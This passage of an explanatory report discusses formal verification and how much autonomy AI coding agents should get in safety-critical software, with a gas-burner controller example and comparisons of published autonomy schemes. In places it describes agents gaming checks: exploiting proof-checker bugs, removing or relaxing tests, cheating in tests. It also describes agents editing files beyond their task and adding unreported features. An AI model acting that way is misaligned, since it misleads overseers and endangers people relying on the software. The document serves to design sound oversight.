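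A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler changes what the code does. A team can use a formally verified compiler such as CompCert, or prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents similar work for the processors in most PCs. Proving properties of the compiled program means the team doesn't have to trust the compiler, and it works for code in any language. But the proof then depends on a model of the processor, and a safety engineer may find a property about memory addresses harder to review than one about temperatures.

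The kernel that checks proofs may have bugs, though its small size makes them easier to find. Accidental errors rarely exploit such a bug, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted might find one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post, warns against relying on proof assistants when the author may be trying to fool them. A team can reduce this risk by checking finished proofs with a second, separately written checker, which takes much less work than having people review the proofs.

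### Is a specification easier to review than code?

Supporters of proof reply that people will always have to check something, and a specification is the easiest thing to check. The contract for `Highest` supports this view, since it has only three lines and a safety engineer can read "no reading is higher than the result" without following a loop. If an agent rewrites the function to run faster, the contract stays the same and the engineer doesn't have to review it again.

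Tolmach and Klaus (2026) are less optimistic in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells that kind of expertise, so it benefits if customers agree. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude formalised the main theorems behind a cryptographic system. The company took the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not as a substitute for thorough peer review.

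Which side is right probably depends on the property. Limits and interlocks, such as "never run the compressor with the vent open", are short, and they are often the most important safety requirements. A full specification for a controller that must fly a smooth approach in gusty wind may be as long and as hard to understand as the code. Some requirements may be impossible to express in the chosen specification language. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing system designs that Wayne has taught and promoted for years.

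Reviewers must also be able to read the notation. The FORGE paper lists as an advantage that developers never see the formal models. Hiding the models makes the tool easier to adopt, but someone at the company must still confirm that the proved properties are the ones the hazard analysis called for.

Concrete examples can help with that review. An engineer who doubts a contract can check whether it would accept 300 as the highest of 300, 420 and 310. OpenNET reports that Anthropic and Theorem tested their Python interpreter in a similar way, running more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and standard Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. These tests checked whether the formal description matched real Python, which the proof could not do.

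The team must then describe the result accurately. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Bhargavan, whose company publishes verified cryptographic software, recommends in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) stating what was verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. Calling the reactor's shutdown software "formally verified" would mislead an assessor. The team could accurately write that, assuming Dafny and the compiler are correct, `Highest` returns the largest number in any non-empty array, and that the proof does not cover the age of the readings or how long the function takes.

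## Should a system's integrity level decide how much autonomy an agent gets?

A system's integrity level should influence how much autonomy an agent gets, but not decide it alone. The level indicates how strong the checks on an agent's work need to be, but not whether those checks exist or whether an agent working on a minor feature can also alter code that a critical function uses.

### The case for a level-based rule

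Under a level-based rule, an agent has the most freedom where a failure would do the least harm. At DAL D, it might write code, test it and merge it into the project's shared code overnight, and an engineer would look at a sample later. At DAL A, an engineer would approve each step.

Suppose a company makes the controller for an industrial gas burner, which runs three pieces of software:

- The shutdown logic closes the fuel valve if the flame goes out, because unburned gas could collect and explode. It is SIL 3.
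- The alarms warn the operator of problems such as low gas pressure. They are SIL 1.
- The report screen shows fuel use and running hours, and has no safety function.

A level-based rule would give an agent little freedom on the shutdown logic, more on the alarms and almost complete freedom on the screen.

The best argument for letting integrity level decide an agent's autonomy is that safety standards already require more effort where failure would do more harm. DO-178C has far more objectives at Level A than at Level D, and an assessor who accepts that difference has already accepted the principle. The rule would also be easy to apply, because safety engineers assign the levels before anyone writes code and assessors know what they mean. A company that invented its own scale of task risk would have to define and defend every grade.

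Reviewers' time is also limited, and the rule directs it to the most dangerous code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring agents more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they did not fully understand. The survey shows only an association. But if overload makes people approve carelessly, requiring approval for every change to the report screen could weaken the review of the shutdown logic.

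A company can use a system's integrity level to decide how much autonomy an agent gets, however capable the agent is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### Existing schemes

Several published schemes already grade the autonomy of agents, but none was written to satisfy DO-178C or IEC 61508.

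#### Three tiers for banks

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sets out a framework for agents that write code in regulated industries. Kang designed it around a Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for functions such as credit approval. The framework sorts each coding task into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Tasks | What the agent does alone | What a person does |
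|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code for functions that need human oversight under the regulator's rules | Writes the code once a person has approved the approach | Approves the approach and later the release |
| 2 | Code that affects customers directly, or affects them indirectly and either uses personal data or cannot be reversed | Writes and tests the code | Approves the release |
| 3 | Internal tools | Writes, tests and releases the code | Deals with problems that monitoring finds |

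A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance department agrees. A single anomaly moves it back. But 20 clean releases are weak evidence, because they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of releases go wrong. That may be enough for a bank's internal logging tool, but not for a burner's alarms.

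Kang estimates that the framework preserves 84–97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. This figure comes from a model, not from measurements. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 at 55%:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 ≈ 0.91.

This average is too high if the percentages count tasks of equal size, because the slow tasks then take up more of the total time. The central estimate falls to 88% and the lowest to 78%. The mix of tasks matters more. Kang's method would give 69% for a safety product with 60% of its tasks in Tier 1, 25% in Tier 2 and 15% in Tier 3.

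#### Levels that an agent earns

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), two researchers at Intel, propose that agents earn their autonomy through evidence. Under their scheme, which is for software in general, an agent gets a level of autonomy for one class of task at a time and loses it automatically if its results get worse.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required first |
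|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and the share of work left unchecked |
| L2 | Finish a task without approval at each step | Review only unverified or disputed work | Proof of every claim or a warning that it is missing, and little unchecked work |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | Exact records of what passed between sessions, and proof for at least 95% of completion claims |
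| L4 | Merge and deploy within a set policy | Set the policy and review audits | Signed records of each item's origin, and success on tasks with known answers |

Khan and K S ran a prototype of the recording system on 45 sessions from one developer. Agents had marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but a check had run between the edit and the claim in only 42.2% of these cases, far below the 95% proposed for L3. The share backed by a passing check is probably even lower, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed.

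The scheme is still mostly a proposal, because nobody has built the part that would enforce the levels. It also takes little account of harm. One of its targets varies with the class of task, but otherwise an agent would need the same evidence to release shutdown logic as to release a report screen.

#### The scheme closest to safety standards

The framework in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the way safety engineers think. It rates each use of a language model by autonomy and impact. Autonomy is assisted, guided, supervised or fully automated. Impact, or how serious a wrong output would be, is low, medium or high. A matrix combines the two ratings into one of four risk levels.

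The researchers liken impact to severity in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, and autonomy to controllability, since people can correct a less autonomous model more easily. In one example, a tool checks requirements and suggests better wording. Its autonomy is "guided" because an engineer must approve each change. Its impact is medium because a badly worded requirement affects later work, and this use is low risk in their matrix.

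A company could also read the matrix in reverse, choosing the highest risk it will accept and looking up how much autonomy that allows at each level of impact. This would be close to a level-based rule, except that impact describes the model's output, not the system it contributes to. A tool that corrects spelling in the shutdown logic's user manual could have a low impact even though the logic is SIL 3. The framework does not yet have a way to measure how reliable a model is.

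#### Levels that describe what agents do

Other schemes describe levels of autonomy but do not specify which is acceptable for a given system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) lists six, from autocomplete to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own, and identifies two as important thresholds for security. At L3 the agent starts running commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's computer or the build server. At L4 people approve only the finished result, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone has seen it. The same product can operate at different levels, depending on how a team uses it.

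*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its six levels for agents on those for self-driving cars. An agent's level depends on how broad an instruction it can carry out, from completing a line of code to making all of a company's systems robust. These levels describe capability more than permission, so they are less useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do.

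The four tiers in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) are more practical for that purpose because they match permissions that an administrator can set. The agent can only read at the lowest tier, propose changes at the second, edit and run code in an isolated workspace at the third, and act on shared code or live systems at the fourth. By contrast, TR 5469's usage levels do not depend on how much freedom the agent has.

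Companies have little experience with graded autonomy so far. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes human control over merging as documented practice, permissions graded by risk as "emerging", and automatic merging of limited-risk changes as experimental.

### What an integrity level leaves out

The expected harm from an agent's work depends on how many errors it makes, how likely the checks are to miss each one, and how much harm a missed error does. An integrity level reflects only the amount of harm or, in IEC 61508, the risk reduction the system must deliver.

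An agent's error rate depends on the task, and the hardest tasks aren't always at the highest integrity levels. In the factory-controller tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 did far worse when independent jobs had to share equipment. A SIL 3 function that compares one signal with a limit may therefore be much easier for an agent than a SIL 1 function that combines twenty signals and decides which alarm to show first.

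A supporter of level-based autonomy could reply that the standards ignore human authors' error rates too. Ignoring them works because the required checks do not depend on who wrote the code. But greater autonomy often removes an informal check, such as a colleague reading the change before it is merged. Most teams do this even at low integrity levels, where the standard may not require it.

#### The most freedom with the fewest checks

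Lower integrity levels require fewer checks, so a rule that set autonomy by level would give agents the most freedom where their mistakes are most likely to go undetected. The requirements at DAL D, set out in Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C's argument, show how much less checking a low level requires.

| Required by DO-178C | DAL D | DAL A |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate high-level requirements that comply with the system requirements and trace to them | Yes | Yes |
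| Tests against the high-level requirements, including abnormal inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation that partitions keep software components apart | Yes | Yes |
| Version control, problem reports and change control | Yes, with lighter rules for some records | Yes |
| Low-level requirements, and tests against them | No | Yes |
| Review of the source code | No | Yes |
| Structural coverage | None | Statement, decision and MC/DC |

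Level D still requires checks on what the program should do and whether it does it, but omits most of the checks that could reveal what else the program does. This is a particular concern with agents, which sometimes add behaviour that nobody requested.

But this objection doesn't prove that code at a lower integrity level needs more human approval than code at a higher one. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 functions at both Level A and Level D. If the required checks catch 99% of the errors at Level A and 60% at Level D, an average of 0.2 errors remain at Level A and eight at Level D. If an engineer who approves every change would catch half of the remaining errors, approval removes 0.1 errors at Level A and four at Level D, which is 40 times as many.

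Approval is still worth more at Level A if an error there does more than 40 times the harm. In aviation it almost certainly does, since Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft and Level D covers minor ones. The answer is less clear for the burner. IEC 61508 allows about 100 times as many failures on demand at SIL 1 as at SIL 3. If that ratio reflects how much worse a SIL 3 failure is, approval is worth only two and a half times as much on the shutdown logic as on the alarms, and slightly different catch rates would make it worth more on the alarms.

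A level-based rule also gives companies a new reason to understate hazards. A lower level already saves them verification work, and under this rule it would let their agents operate with less supervision. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous an understated hazard can be.

### One repository, several levels

An agent usually has access to a whole repository, the shared store of a project's code, tests and build scripts. A task on a feature with a low integrity level can therefore change files that software with a higher integrity level also uses.

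#### How partitioning works

Safety engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in the running product. If the report screen and the shutdown logic share a processor, a bug in the screen could overwrite the logic's memory, use up its processor time or block a device it needs. Engineers prevent this with partitioning, in which the hardware and operating system give each component its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, and stop it from exceeding them.

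In ISO 26262, "freedom from interference" means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Under IEC 61508, a developer who combines functions with different SILs must show that the functions are sufficiently independent, or treat all the software as having the highest SIL among them. DO-178C requires the team to confirm the integrity of partitions even at Level D, because a fault in Level D software could otherwise reach Level A software.

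Partitioning controls what the software can do while it runs, but not who can edit the source code. Suppose the screen and the shutdown logic both use a function that averages the flame sensor's signal over the last 0.4 seconds. The logic closes the fuel valve when the average falls below half its normal value. An engineer asks the agent to smooth the screen's flame chart, so the agent changes the averaging period to five seconds.

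If the flame suddenly goes out, the average now takes 2.5 seconds to fall by half, up from 0.2 seconds. If the valve must close within one second, the agent has made the burner unsafe while working on a screen with no safety function. The partition cannot prevent this, because both components contain the altered function and neither interferes with the other.

The agent could have the same effect without editing shared source code, by changing a compiler setting in a build script or relaxing a test's time limit because the test fails occasionally.

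#### How often agents change shared files

Agents change build and deployment files infrequently, but often enough to matter. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' merged pull requests (proposed changes that were accepted into a repository) in two large datasets. In each dataset, about 4.5% of them changed both the application's code and its infrastructure files. When an agent changed only one infrastructure file, that file usually controlled how the project is automatically built, tested and released.

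In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 8,031 pull requests in which agents had edited a common type of configuration file. Files that control automatic building and testing made up 3.25% of the agents' changes. Builds succeeded 75.6% of the time after changes to these files and 74.9% of the time after other changes, and Ghaleb concludes that changes to these files are as reliable as ordinary code. This is weak reassurance for safety-critical software, because a build can also succeed after an agent removes a failing test.

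Neither study counted how many of the changes were unrequested. Many probably had good reasons, such as adding a library that a new feature needed. But in a safety product, even a justified change to a shared build script affects the highest-integrity software built with it.

#### Partitioning write access

A company can apply the idea of partitioning to its repository by giving each file the highest integrity level of anything it helps to produce. The averaging function, the build script and the shutdown tests would all be SIL 3. An agent working on the report screen could then edit only files that only the screen uses. It could read the other files and propose changes to them, but those changes would go through the SIL 3 process.

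To smooth the chart, the agent would copy the averaging function into the screen's own code and change the copy. Programmers normally avoid duplicating code because they may later fix a bug in one copy and forget the other. Here the duplication is useful because it keeps a cosmetic change from affecting the fuel valve.

Computer security has had a similar rule since the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba proposed that a program should not write to data of higher integrity than its own. Biba's model also stops programs from reading data of lower integrity. This suggests that a coding agent working on the shutdown logic should not take instructions from notes that a less supervised agent can edit.

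As with approved tests, the team should enforce these limits with file permissions rather than instructions. *Hedwig* (2026) found in a survey that developers want strict oversight of some files and much lighter oversight of others, and argues that the tool should enforce the distinction while the agent runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a similar preference. When asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 34% of those who answered mentioned limits such as permissions, approval checkpoints and protection of sensitive data.

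The company can find each file's level from the build system, which records what goes into each program. Kang's framework contains a similar check, but applies it too late. A change to an internal library goes to Tier 1 if the credit-approval software uses the library directly. But if the change also affects customers directly, the algorithm assigns it to Tier 2 before checking what depends on the library. The additional risk therefore reduces oversight, which Kang states can't happen. A company that adapts the framework should check dependencies first.

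Separate repositories for each level are simpler and safer, but they make it harder to coordinate changes. If a company can't separate the levels, it should follow IEC 61508's approach to such software and supervise the agent as if every file it can edit were SIL 3.

### Letting autonomy follow the checks

The main alternative is to let an agent act alone only to the extent that an independent check will catch its mistakes. EASA's September 2026 statement and the tool confidence levels for cars already base how much trust a tool needs on this principle.

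In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) describes using agents to build KubeStellar Console, a program for managing groups of computers. In the first weeks, the agents broke builds and changed files they had not been asked to touch. Anderson gradually added written instructions, tests, measurements and automatic responses, and gave the agents more freedom as these improved. The project now has 74 automated workflows and 32 nightly test suites, and its tests cover 91% of the code. At the highest maturity level, agents find problems, merge fixes and reverse failed changes without human approval.

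Anderson considers testing the most important investment and argues that autonomy should result from good feedback rather than define progress. The evidence comes from one project, where the highest level had been running for about a week. A team can also reverse a bad change to a dashboard, but not an explosion caused by a burner. Anderson's model still takes account of harm, because even at the highest level it requires people to review high-risk parts of the code, however confident the AI is.

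A rule that bases autonomy on checking could give agents more freedom on the SIL 3 shutdown logic than on the report screen, because people check the logic more thoroughly. This makes sense for drafting. If engineers will compare every line with the requirements and test the result, it matters little whether the agent asked for permission at each step.

The rule can't justify letting the agent approve its own work or change the tests, because its autonomy depends on those checks. The agent also shouldn't decide when a check is necessary. In the car-electronics trial at AUMOVIO, Zinovyeva and colleagues let developers run the code checker themselves, because the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether that code needs checking.

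The rule's weakness is that no set of checks catches everything. An agent and a reviewer may both misread a requirement, and the harm from the mistake depends on what the software controls. A company that considered only the checks would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a missed fault the same in software that controls a fuel valve as in software that draws a chart.

### A combined rule

The two rules can work together because they answer different questions. The integrity level determines how much checking the work needs, and the rule based on checking determines whether that checking actually happens. A company could apply them in three steps:

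1. Find the highest integrity level of anything the agent can change with its current write access.
2. Use that level to decide which independent checks must take place before the agent's work reaches the product.
3. Let the agent act alone only if those checks exist, run whether or not the agent requests them, and are beyond its control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar combination for AI agents in general. Companies would match human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

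A good record should count for more at low integrity levels, where a company can collect enough evidence. If engineers read 300 alarm changes that had passed their tests and found no further errors, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes contain an error that reading would reveal. That might justify reading only a sample in future. The same record wouldn't be enough for the shutdown logic, where one missed error in 1,000 changes could be too many.

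### The burner controller under each rule

The three rules lead to different permissions for the burner's software. In this example, engineers write tests for the shutdown logic from its requirements, review every line and use a static analyser. They also write tests for the alarms, but nobody has to read the alarm code. The report screen has only the tests that the agent writes.

In the table, approving a change means accepting that it meets its requirements, and merging it means adding it to the shared code. Running means executing code and tests in an isolated workspace, never on a real burner.

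| Software | Action by the agent | Level-based rule | Rule based on checking | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown logic (SIL 3) | Draft | Yes, with approval at each step | Yes | Yes |
| | Run | Only with permission each time | Yes | Yes |
| | Approve | No | No | No |
| | Merge | No | Yes, once every check has passed | No |
| | Change requirements or tests | No | Propose only | Propose only |
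| Alarms (SIL 1) | Draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Approve | Yes, and an engineer samples later | No | No |
| | Merge | Yes, once the tests pass | Only after an engineer has read the change | Only after an engineer has read the change |
| | Change requirements or tests | Propose only | Propose only | Propose only |
| Report screen (no SIL) | Draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
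| | Approve | Yes | No | Yes, for files that only the screen uses |
| | Merge | Yes | Only after an independent check | Yes, for files that only the screen uses |
| | Change requirements or tests | Yes | Propose only | Yes, for the screen's own |

The level-based rule and the rule based on checking differ most on merging. The level-based rule lets the agent merge changes to the screen and the alarms but not the shutdown logic. The rule based on checking lets it merge changes to the shutdown logic, where people have checked everything, but changes to the screen or the alarms only after someone independent has checked them.

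For the shutdown logic, the combined rule gives the agent more freedom than the level-based rule where that saves time. An agent that has to ask before every test run will interrupt an engineer dozens of times a day, and those interruptions add almost no safety if the workspace is isolated. Letting the agent merge would save an engineer only a few seconds per change, and misuse of that permission could bypass every other check. The saving is not worth that risk, because even the most honest model in the cheating tests described earlier sometimes cheated.

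The alarms are the hardest case. Suppose the agent is improving the low-pressure alarm and adds a feature that mutes it after ten warnings in an hour, to avoid annoying the operator. The engineers' tests pass because none of them triggers the alarm eleven times. Under the level-based rule, the agent merges the change, and an engineer might see it later in a sample. Someone who read the change would probably notice the mute in a few minutes.

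A manufacturer could reasonably object that AI-written SIL 1 code would face a check that human-written code may not. But a programmer who added a mute would usually mention it to a colleague, whereas an agent may not report it. Alarm code is also usually short, so the check adds little work, and the manufacturer could reduce that work once it has a record like the 300 changes described above.

The rule based on checking seems too strict for the report screen. Requiring an engineer to check every new colour or column heading would take time away from the shutdown logic without making the burner safer. The combined rule lets the agent do almost anything with the screen's own files, as long as partitioning works and a script confirms that each change stays within them. That condition is necessary because, under a rule based only on the task's level, the agent could merge the flame chart's five-second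 average into the shared function.

The company also needs to check that the screen has no safety function. If maintenance staff use its running-hours counter to decide when to replace the flame sensor, an error in the counter could leave a worn-out sensor in service. In that case, safety engineers would have to reassess the counter, and the company should remove the agent's write access to it until they finish.
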